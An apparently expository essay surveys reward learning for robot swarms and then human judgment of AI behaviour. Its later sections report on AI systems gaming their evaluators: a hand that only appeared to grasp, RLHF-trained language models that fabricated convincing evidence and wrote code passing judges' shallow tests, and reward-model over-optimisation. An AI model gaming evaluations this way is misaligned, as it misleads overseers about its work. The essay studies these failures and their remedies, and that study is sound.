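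This weakens Akrour and colleagues' first premise, that the expert cannot write a reward for the individual robot. With automatic design she doesn't need one, provided she can write a score for the group and has a good simulator. Akrour and colleagues doubted she would have such a simulator, and automatically designed swarms do usually perform worse in reality than in simulation.

The group score is also hard to write. Gharbi and colleagues think a skilled professional with some experience of mathematical modelling should write it, rather than the person who will use the robots. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenSwarm*, add that engineers have to keep refining the formula by hand, which slows development.

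Outside the laboratory, it may not be clear what the formula should include. Garzón Ramos and Hauert note that most automatic methods still treat the swarm as a closed system, with little uncertainty from outside. A real swarm will meet people, animals and other machines, and it must also be safe, affordable and acceptable to regulators. They call this "a mess", the systems theorist Russell Ackoff's term for a set of problems that cannot be solved one at a time.

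### Copying a swarm that already works

Several researchers have trained swarms by imitation, so Sebag and colleagues' statement that swarm robotics has no demonstrations is not literally true. In 2017, Šošić and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to movements recorded from two simulated particle models. They assumed that all members of the swarm were interchangeable and shared one reward function, which reduced the problem to learning a reward for a single agent. In Turing Learning, which Li, Gauci and Groß published in 2016, robots imitate other robots without anyone having to list the features that matter.

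Gharbi and colleagues point out that these methods need a working version of the behaviour before they start, because somebody must already have programmed the particles or robots that provide the demonstrations.

In *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems*, Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024) wanted three simulated drones to gather, find a home position or avoid inactive drones. To obtain demonstrations, they wrote a reward for each task and trained expert drones for 100,000 episodes, which took about seven hours per task. The learners then needed only 10,000 episodes and an hour to reproduce the experts' behaviour closely. The method is useful for its intended purpose of studying a swarm whose controller is inaccessible, such as a flock of birds or someone else's encrypted robots, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a behaviour that no swarm has yet.

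*Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) describes another approach, round-robin behaviour cloning, in which one person steers the robots in a team one at a time, since nobody can steer the whole team at once. It did more than three times as well as several other single-demonstrator methods. But the person still has to know what each robot should do, and Mattson reports that the method needs consistent demonstrations and can fail when the robots reach unfamiliar situations.

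### Demonstrating only where the robots should end up

With Gharbi and colleagues' method, Demo-Cho, the user demonstrates where the robots should be at the end of the mission, not how they should behave to get there. Demo-Cho infers an objective function from these demonstrations and uses Chocolate to search for a suitable controller.

To compare final positions, the program measures how far each robot is from every black or white region and from its nearest neighbour. It converts each distance x into

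10^(−2x/d)

where d is the diameter of the arena. A robot at the landmark gets 1, a robot half the arena's diameter away gets 0.1, and one a full diameter away gets 0.01. If a wall blocks the straight path to a region, the value is 0. For each landmark, the program sorts the values from highest to lowest, because it doesn't matter which robot is in which place.

The candidate objective function is a weighted sum of these values. Demo-Cho finds the weights by apprenticeship learning, an early form of inverse reinforcement learning:

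1. It starts with a random controller and records the final positions that this controller produces in simulation.
2. It fits a support vector machine, which finds the weights that best separate the demonstrations from the results of all the controllers so far.
3. Chocolate searches for the controller that scores highest with these weights.
4. Demo-Cho adds the new controller's results to the collection and returns to the second step.

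Suppose three robots have to gather in a black circle. In the demonstration they are all there, so the values for that landmark are (1, 1, 1). The current controller brings two robots into the circle but leaves the third half an arena away, which gives (1, 1, 0.1). Only the last value differs, so the program puts all the weight on the robot furthest from the circle. Chocolate then looks for a controller that brings that robot into the circle too.

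The researchers tested Demo-Cho on the four missions in the table, with a swarm of 20 e-pucks in an arena of about five square metres. For each mission, they gave Demo-Cho five examples of the final positions, while Chocolate and EvoStick received the original objective function. Each method designed ten controllers per mission, and the researchers tested each one once in simulation and once on the real robots.

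In simulation, the three methods did about equally well on all four missions. All of them did worse on the real robots, where Demo-Cho again matched Chocolate. Both beat EvoStick at aggregation with ambient cues, but the methods did not clearly differ on the other missions. The objective functions for aggregation and shelter also reward speed, which a picture of the final positions cannot show, yet Demo-Cho did no worse on those missions than the others. This may be because the robots have to start gathering early for all of them to arrive within 180 seconds.

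Demo-Cho used 500,000 simulated runs to design a controller, in 50 rounds of 10,000, whereas Chocolate and EvoStick used 10,000 each. Gharbi and colleagues say that they did not intend a fair comparison, since the other two methods had the advantage of knowing the objective function. Demo-Cho's behaviour usually resembled the demonstrations after about 10 rounds and rarely improved after 40. A user might therefore be able to stop after 10 rounds, which would still take ten times as many runs as either of the other methods.

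The learned weights are mostly sensible. In homing, they reward robots for being near the black circle and, to a lesser extent, near each other. In the shelter mission, the highest weight for the white area is on the sixth-furthest robot from it. Gharbi and colleagues suggest that this is because five robots often fail to get in, so there is no benefit in requiring every robot to enter.

Demo-Cho's weights for coverage are odd because they reward the swarm for having a robot near each black circle, although the robots are supposed to avoid the circles. They also slightly penalise the swarm for having several more robots close by. In an evenly spread swarm, some robot will always be near each circle, so the weights describe the demonstrations. The resulting controllers worked well apart from two outliers, but the inferred objective hardly expresses the ban on the circles. In an arena with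 different hazards, the same weights might attract robots to those hazards. Skalse and colleagues found this weakness in rewards inferred from demonstrations.

Final positions, like other examples of a finished outcome, cannot specify a movement or a preferred route, so Demo-Cho could not learn flocking or patrolling. The current version also does not account for objects, so it could not learn to collect litter, although Gharbi and colleagues plan to add such missions.

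The Demo-Cho researchers also had to judge the results with the original objective functions, which would not exist for a user who cannot write one. They suggest testing a swarm against examples held back from training. To compare Demo-Cho fairly with other methods, they suggest having two experts each write an objective function. The first function would be used to train the other methods, and the second to test every method, including Demo-Cho.

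Sebag and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad, because a user who has no idea how the robots should behave may still be able to demonstrate where they should end up.

### Which robot deserves the credit?

An expert can compare two runs of a swarm even when the movement matters more than the final positions. The learner then has to work out which robots, and which of their actions, made one run better. Suppose one boat in a fleet of five steers badly, and the expert prefers a run in which all five steer well. If the reward model gives all five boats a low reward for the worse run, it discourages four of them from doing what they did right.

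The early preference-learning experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Akrour and colleagues tested PPL on at most two robots, and their 2012 APRIL experiments included no robot teams.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, simulate five uncrewed boats defending an island against five faster attackers. After each run, the evaluator labels each defending boat good or poor. The program treats each pairing of a good boat with a poor one as a comparison and fits a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. If two of the five boats are labelled poor, one run yields six comparisons.

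Kim and colleagues tested three rules. The boats had to stay inside a circle, avoid crossing each other's paths dangerously, and take on one attacker each. The table compares the accuracy of reward models trained on labels for whole teams with those trained on labels for single boats. It also shows how the boats' behaviour changed after further training with the single-boat kind of model.

| Rule | Accuracy with team labels | Accuracy with boat labels | Compliance before and after | Island defended before and after |
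|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 85.3% → 84.7% |
| Avoid crossing paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% |
| One attacker each | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

Labels for single boats made no difference to the first rule, which a boat can follow or break on its own, but helped a great deal with the other two, which depend on what several boats do. Even so, the boats' behaviour improved only modestly. Kim and colleagues added the learned reward to the original reward for defending the island. When they gave the learned reward much more weight, the boats stopped defending the island.

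In this study, a program written by ChatGPT, rather than a person, labelled the boats by checking the simulator's logs against the three rules. The researchers used 10,000 runs for each reward model, which could take a person more than 800 hours to watch at normal speed. When they deliberately changed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points on the two harder rules, so the method can tolerate some labelling mistakes.

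More basically, the evaluator must know how a good boat behaves. That requirement is reasonable for a rule about collisions, but an expert who knows only what the group should achieve may be unable to say which robot in a successful swarm did well. A robot that stands still far from the others might be useless, or it might be holding the formation in place.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by judging only the team. Their agents receive no reward until the end of a run. The program takes pairs of runs and records the one with the higher final reward as the better one. It then assumes that the team's reward at each step is a weighted sum of individual rewards:

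R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + … + a constant

where r₁ is the first agent's reward, which depends on what that agent saw and did, and w₁ is the weight of its contribution. The program adjusts the weights and the individual rewards until the sums explain which runs were better. If two runs differ only in what the second agent did, the comparison shows whether its action helped. Most runs differ in many ways, so the program needs many comparisons to separate the agents' contributions.

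Each agent then learns from its own reward, while a central program that observes the whole team estimates how well the run is going. The agents therefore share information during training, but afterwards each acts on its own observations. Bui and colleagues prove that the agents' separate improvements, multiplied by the weights, add up to an improvement for the team. The proof relies on the weighted sum, which cannot represent an action that is useful only if another agent does its part.

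The experiments used battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with five to ten units on the agents' side. In battles of five Protoss units against five, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the final reward never won, while the method won 44% of the time. In another version, a small language model read summaries of the runs and chose the better one, based partly on whether the units stayed in formation. This raised the win rate to 48%. Across all nine scenarios, the language model's judgments added an average of 3.4 percentage points.

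Dividing the reward between the agents seems to account for little of the success in larger battles. With ten units on each side, giving each agent its own reward instead of a shared one raised the win rate from 36.2% to 38.2% for one type of army and from 26.2% to 27.8% for another. These gains are smaller than the variation between training runs, so most of the improvement over the standard algorithm must have come from learning a reward for each step. Ten units are few for a swarm. The game supplied the final reward, so the study does not test whether a person could judge the team.

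### When nobody knows what the swarm can do

The experts discussed so far had a goal, but sometimes a designer with a new type of robot only wants to know what a swarm of them could do. Mattson and Brown (2023) developed a method for this situation in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*. The person only has to say which behaviours look alike.

Their simplest robot has two wheels and one sensor, which detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The controller consists of four numbers, the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor detects a robot and when it doesn't. All 24 robots in the swarm use the same four numbers. Depending on their values, the swarm may gather, disperse, follow the walls, chase each other in a ring or mill about in a circle. In a random sample of 1,000 controllers, 77.7% produced no recognisable collective behaviour.

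Novelty search looks for controllers whose behaviour differs from everything it has found before. This requires a measure of how different two behaviours are. In an earlier method from 2018, experts had chosen five measurements for this purpose, including the robots' average speed and how widely they were scattered. Mattson and Brown let a neural network learn the measure instead:

1. The program simulates 10,000 random controllers and turns the robots' trails at the end of each run into a small grey picture.
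2. The network learns to convert each picture into five numbers. A picture and a rotated, cropped copy of it should receive similar numbers, and two different pictures should receive different ones.
3. A person sorts a small fraction of the pictures into kinds of behaviour, adding a new kind whenever none of the existing ones fits. The program uses these answers to refine the network.
4. Novelty search varies the controllers over 100 generations, favouring those whose five numbers are far from their nearest neighbours among all the behaviours found so far.
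5. The program groups the results and shows the person one example from each group.

In the second and third steps, the network learns from sets of three pictures, called triplets. Two of the pictures, a and p, belong together, and the third, n, does not. The penalty is

max( distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + m, 0 )

where m is the margin by which the odd picture should be further away. If the distances are 2 and 2.5 and the margin is 1, the penalty is 0.5. It disappears once the odd picture is at least 1 further away than the matching one.

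Sorting pictures uses the person's time efficiently. If she puts ten pictures into one kind and ten into another, the program can form 1,800 triplets from her 20 answers. Asking her about triplets directly would yield only one per answer.

To avoid wasting simulations, the program also discards controllers that are unlikely to produce interesting behaviour, such as those that make robots barely move or ignore each other. This reduced the share of uninteresting behaviour in random samples from 77.7% to 40.1%.

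Mattson and Brown tested the learned measure on 200 labelled pictures by checking how often it placed two pictures of the same kind closer together than two of different kinds. They also tried a robot that has a second sensor and a controller with nine numbers, including the sensor's angle.

| Measure of similarity | Accuracy, one sensor | Accuracy, two sensors | Kinds of behaviour found, one sensor | Kinds of behaviour found, two sensors |
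|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements chosen by experts | 84.7% | 67.5% | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Network without human answers | 86.5% | 72.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Network with human answers and filter | 88.1% | 74.3% | 6.0 | 6.1 |

With one sensor, the new method found the six behaviours that researchers already knew. With two sensors, it found about one more kind of behaviour than the experts' measurements did. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training on unlabelled pictures, while the person's answers and the filter together added about two percentage points.

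The experiments revealed two behaviours that were new for robots this simple. In one, an outer ring of robots circles an inner ring. In the other, the robots follow each other along a closed path that bends inwards in places. This second behaviour is very rare. It turned up once in 160 random samples and occasionally in the search with the experts' measurements, but Mattson and Brown's own method never found it. A catalogue produced in this way may therefore be missing the behaviour that the designer would have wanted.

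The person using this method doesn't need a reward, a demonstration or even a goal, but she gets a list of possibilities rather than a solution to a particular problem. She judges only still pictures of the robots' trails, which would not show, for example, whether the robots were exchanging radio messages. The simulation had no noise or friction, although Mattson reports that he and his colleagues later ran behaviours discovered this way on real robots.

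### Instructions for a swarm

Ji and colleagues' system, GenSwarm, starts from a written instruction and needs no objective function to produce a controller. It uses several copies of a language model with different roles:

1. One copy turns the instruction into a list of constraints, such as a minimum distance between robots.
2. Another lists the functions that the program will need. Some run on each robot, and others run on a central computer, for example to assign each robot a place in a circle.
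3. Further copies write the functions and check them against the constraints.
4. The system runs the code in a simulator, where a vision-language model watches a video and reports any faults. A person can also comment.
5. The system installs the program on the real robots.

In one demonstration, several robots had to surround another robot that moved at random. Writing the code took about six minutes, and installing it took two. When a person said a circle of radius 1 metre seemed too large and suggested 0.8 metres, the system made the change.

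Ji and colleagues tested GenSwarm in simulation on ten tasks, with 100 trials of each, and it succeeded in 81% of trials on average. In a comparison on six of the tasks that used an older language model, GenSwarm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 40% for Code as Policies and 31% for MetaGPT, two general systems for writing code. The figures for those two systems exclude programs that would not run. Without the vision-language model, GenSwarm still succeeded in 71% of trials, so having a model watch the videos made little difference.

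The success rates depend on formulas that the researchers wrote for each task. GenSwarm did not use these formulas to write the code, but some are so lenient that a swarm can pass without following the instruction. In the aggregation task, the robots had to "aggregate as quickly as possible and avoid colliding with each other". The swarm passes if every robot's distance to its nearest neighbour is less than 1. Eight robots standing in close pairs in the four corners of the arena would pass. They would also pass the test for coverage, where the robots are supposed to spread out evenly, because it only requires the rectangle around the swarm to fill more than 80% of the arena and all robots to be about equally far from their nearest neighbours.

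The instructions also differ in how much of the solution they contain. The aggregation instruction states only a goal for the group, but the flocking instruction tells the robots to stay together, move in the same direction and keep at least half a metre apart, which are well-known rules for the individual members of a flock. The coverage instruction is to divide the arena into as many sections as there are robots and send one robot to the centre of each. Someone who can write this has already solved most of the design problem. Ji and colleagues found that detailed instructions usually worked better than ambiguous ones, so an expert who knows only the goal should expect a lower success rate.

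The robots had more help than a typical swarm would. They had no onboard cameras, so an indoor tracking system measured every robot's position and sent each one information about its surroundings. Some functions ran on the central computer, which had information about the whole group. Ji and colleagues list sensing and navigation as future work, and suggest that harder tasks will require reinforcement learning as well as language models.

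Other recent systems restrict what the language model can write. *CommandSwarm* (2026) converts spoken or written commands into behaviour trees, diagrams that determine what a robot does next. The language model may use only actions from an approved list. A safety filter checks the command first, and an ordinary program checks the finished tree before it runs in a simulator. These checks can catch a forbidden or malformed action, but they cannot establish that 20 robots following the tree will do what the user intended.

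*Auto-HSI* (2026) lets an operator describe a formation or movement in her own words and choose a gesture to trigger it. A language model then writes the code that runs on each robot. The operator can keep directing the group with further gestures, so the robots do not have to rely entirely on self-organisation. Extending the method to swarms that coordinate only by self-organisation, as in Akrour and colleagues' original example, is still future work.

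## Whether people can judge what they cannot do

Comparisons, sorted pictures and corrected instructions all rely on people being able to tell a better attempt from a worse one, even when they cannot demonstrate the behaviour themselves. This is the third premise of Akrour and colleagues' argument.

People can plainly judge some behaviours they cannot perform. Anyone can see whether a simulated hopper has turned over backwards and landed on its foot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' work, reports that the researchers also wrote a reward function for the backflip, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increases with height. Writing it took two hours, whereas answering comparisons took less than an hour, and the researchers found the resulting flip a lot less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

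### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 study, argued in 2022 that evaluating a solution is generally easier than producing one. A buyer can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either. The same is true of many mathematical problems, such as sudoku, where completing a grid may take an hour but checking it takes a minute.

John Wentworth objected in the same year, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that such puzzles are a biased sample, because they belong to a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anybody can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

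The counterexample is less damaging if the judge can choose which programs she is given, because she can accept only short ones that obviously stop. But a robot's policy is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and she cannot require one she understands.

An expert who judges individual attempts well can still judge a policy poorly, depending on what she has to check. One run is enough to show that a robot can do a backflip. To establish that a nursing robot will never hurt a patient, she would have to consider every situation it might meet, and the runs she watches are only a small sample of these.

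Reward learning can work with an unreliable judge if her mistakes are random, because they cancel out over many answers. If she makes the same mistake every time, more answers only reinforce it in the learned reward.

### What an observer cannot see

The best-known example of people repeating a mistake is from 2017, when a simulated hand hovered in front of an object and only appeared to grasp it. People rewarded what looked like a grasp, and they could not have caught the error by comparing more clips because every clip showed the same viewpoint.

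OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth without needing any extra skill. But somebody first had to notice that the hand only appeared to grasp the ball. That was easy in this task, but the same kind of failure could go unnoticed in a task that the researchers understood less well.

Forces and energy use are similarly hidden. Other effects appear only after the comparison is made. A doctor who compares two courses of treatment after a month cannot see what they will do to the tumour within a year, and may prefer one merely because it has fewer side effects.

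Some differences show up only over many trials. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, and a doctor compares one patient on each. In 30% of such pairs only A's patient recovers, in 20% only B's does, and in the other half the results are the same. When the results differ, she will choose the worse treatment two times out of five, even though she saw both outcomes perfectly. These mistakes are random, so she can overcome them by comparing large groups, but a person judging a robot can't watch hundreds of runs and average them by eye.

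The expert may also see no difference between two attempts. Early in training, both often look worthless. Later, both may look equally good, and the robot stops improving once she can no longer tell its attempts apart. Reporting a tie only wastes a question, but if she feels obliged to choose and picks the run with the better camera angle, the angle becomes part of the learned goal.

### Do people judge results or decisions?

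Even if a person sees everything relevant, the learner has to know what she is judging. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she compares the reward in each segment, whereas Knox and colleagues think she compares regret, a measure of how good the decisions were.

They illustrate the difference with two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a nearly certain crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clip, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash. Most people would presumably prefer the escape.

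Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. Participants learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and drove the van. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

Each model of preference was scored by its average penalty on people's answers, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the regret model describes people better. Neither describes them well, since these penalties correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 54% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

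Among pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started. The summed-reward model does not account for this change in position.

When the researchers trained policies on the answers, both models produced near-optimal driving with plenty of data. With small sets of answers, the regret model succeeded more often. Without a second round of answers, which the researchers had collected solely to help it, the summed-reward model produced a policy that was worse than driving at random.

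The task suits this section's question fairly well, because Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad driving is easy to recognise but the best route is hard to work out. However, the participants knew the price of every cell, whereas an expert with an unfamiliar robot would have to judge its decisions without that information.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the learner assumes they judge results. The learner then treats the number it assigns to each step as a reward, when it actually measures how far the action falls short of the best one. The best actions get 0 and all others get negative numbers.

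An agent trained on these numbers can still behave well, because always choosing the best action avoids every deduction. But comparisons of segments of equal length leave an added constant undetermined, so the best actions might get 0.1 instead of 0, and the agent would then gain by never finishing. The numbers also apply only to the surroundings in which people gave their answers. If somebody moves a wall, different actions become good, even though people still want the same thing.

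The opposite error occurs when people judge results but the learner assumes they judge decisions. For example, people prefer a run in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins to a run in which that person buys no ticket, and the learner concludes that buying tickets is wise.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how the question is put. Judging decisions takes expertise, but luck and delayed effects can mislead someone who cannot do the task and judges results instead.

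### When a system learns to look right

The hand in front of the camera was easy to recognise as a trick when seen from the side. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval could also make a language model's mistakes harder to detect. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for Christiano and colleagues' approach when applied to language models.

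In one task, a language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments it processes), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, but the judges did not. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

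The models were trained on three different rewards. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who mostly wrote a few simple tests, and it matched their judgments almost as well as their judgments matched one another.

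| Training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. Even before training, judges given three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the answers, and they would have misjudged half by guessing at random. After training with the first reward, they misjudged more than half. Lack of effort does not explain this, since the judges used all the available time and the students spent slightly longer on each program than before.

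The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the experiment but found two problems in its code. During training, the code cut each passage off so early that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. It also never gave the reward models the passage. The model could therefore only learn to sound right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

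Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two experiments.

They blame the missing text for the misleading behaviour, but their results do not fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or one of the smaller changes must have mattered too.

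The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many training systems cut off long texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but some evidence about what happens when a judge lacks the relevant information. An expert who cannot do the task may well lack it too. If neither she nor the reward model can detect what makes an attempt good, training will instead improve whatever they can detect.

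### Why more training can make things worse

Over-optimisation can occur even if the judge makes no mistakes. A reward model trained on a limited number of answers will overrate some behaviour, and the more thoroughly an agent searches for high scores, the more of this behaviour it finds.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect with a simulated expert, because human answers would have been too expensive. The expert was a large reward model whose scores were treated as the truth. The paper trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons, then trained a language model to maximise the smaller models' scores. It also tested a simpler method, in which the language model wrote n replies and the one that the small reward model scored highest was kept.

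In both cases the true score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. For the method that picks the best of n replies, the true score fits the formula

R = d (α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice has moved from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The square of d is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The best point is at d = α / 2β.

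With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 replies. If the program picks from 60,000 replies, the true score drops to 1.16. The extra replies mostly give it more chances to find one that the reward model overrates.

Random errors alone would not cause this drop. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Half of any gain in the learned score is then real and half comes from the error, so the true score improves more slowly but never falls. It falls only if the errors follow a different pattern, for example if they are larger for unusual behaviour that the judge has never compared. The pattern of the errors matters more than their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates everything by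 the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks all outputs correctly.

Recent experiments mostly confirm that learned and true scores diverge, but the true score does not always collapse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives one of the clearest examples, from a model trained to answer medical questions with rewards from a rubric. The true score, measured on a separate set of questions, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. It then declined and was below that peak at step 600, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

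In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% and then to 33% within the first 45 training steps, while its reward increased. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found a milder effect, in which true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the learned score was not matched by a gain in the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in true quality in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

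All these curves come from language models, where a program can score thousands of outputs. A robot trained by one expert usually has no true score to plot, so the expert would notice over-optimisation only if she could see the robot getting worse.

### More answers and more varied questions

The obvious remedy is to ask the expert about the new behaviour the agent has found. If the reward model overrates a hand that hovers in front of the camera, the expert's answers about a few clips filmed from the side would correct it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human answers slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

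Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much additional answers can achieve. Their model treats the possible replies as random draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. If K is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance d, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given request, the true score can improve by at most

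σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of two quantities limits how much the policy can improve: the information in the comparisons, and the distance the policy may move from its starting point. Letting the policy move further achieves nothing if there are too few comparisons to choose well among so many replies, and a policy that has to stay close to its starting point cannot use what it has learned from many comparisons.

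Because of the logarithm, asking the expert for more answers adds little improvement. If σ and p are both 1, quality can improve by at most 3.3 with 100 comparisons and at most 4.5 with 10,000, so a hundred times as many answers raises the limit by only about a third.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The best true score that each smaller model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted. This held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The test also used fixed sets of comparisons, so it doesn't cover algorithms that select each comparison based on earlier labels.

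Gao and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models predicted the simulated expert's preferences hardly better than chance. Akrour and colleagues' robots needed far fewer comparisons, but their tasks were much simpler. Someone who can make only a few dozen comparisons should still stop training early, before the agent's behaviour differs much from the attempts she compared.

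### Letting the judge abstain or check one part

A person who cannot tell two attempts apart can say so. Knox and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, discarded the pairs for which people answered "can't tell". This keeps guesses out of the data when people know the limits of their judgment.

Wen and colleagues' judges were often confident when they were wrong. After the model was trained, the judges accepted more of its wrong answers to reading questions and reported 100% confidence in them. The students who judged programs were more cautious. When they accepted a faulty program, they mostly reported 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard it is to rule out every bug. The payment rules discouraged both groups from answering "unsure", so the judges might have given that answer more often under other rules.

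Another approach is to judge a task in parts, as with a rubric or labels for single boats in a fleet. The students in Wen and colleagues' study did this unprompted when they tested programs on a few inputs. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After RLHF, a wrong program could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

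Checking parts of the agent's work therefore works best when the agent cannot predict which parts the judge will check. A student who tested large numbers and odd inputs as well as simple ones would have caught more of the faulty programs, but she would have needed to know which inputs were likely to make a program fail.

### Assistants for the judge

Several proposals use AI systems to help a person judge work that she could not assess alone.

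- In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person first trains assistants on tasks she can judge. The assistants then help her judge a harder task, and the agent trained on that task can become an assistant for the next.
- A critique model points out possible faults in a piece of work, and the person checks whether they are real.
- In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

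All three methods replace one hard judgment with several easier ones. For a swarm, one assistant could count how many robots contributed to the result, and another could find when robots nearly collided. The expert would still decide which run was better, but she would not have to watch 20 robots at once. Errors can accumulate in recursive reward modelling, because if an assistant overlooks collisions, every judgment that relies on it will be made without that information.

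The evidence for critiques and debate is encouraging but comes mostly from text. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a language model's critiques helped people notice faults in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including faults other people had planted to mislead them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Those who followed a debate between two models that had read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those without help.

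The judges in the debates could also see which quotations came from the story. Wen and colleagues' experiment came from a similar line of research and used the same collection of stories, but its reward models had no opponent to point out false claims and no way to check quotations. This difference supports Chandna and colleagues' view that the missing information made the outcome much worse. It also suggests that a judge does not need to see everything if someone with an interest in contradicting the first speaker has seen it.

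Wen and colleagues regard such assistance as the most promising response to their results, but note that few studies have tested it on errors that look convincing. Their own test of an automatic detector, which uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a program is faulty, shows why such studies matter. This kind of detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model that had learned to please its judges, it did hardly better than guessing.

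An expert could help with less effort by examining a few attempts thoroughly instead of all of them briefly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that frequent audits reduce the share of the learned score that has no basis in true quality. The expert could audit an occasional run using the extra views and control data that Merk and colleagues suggest.
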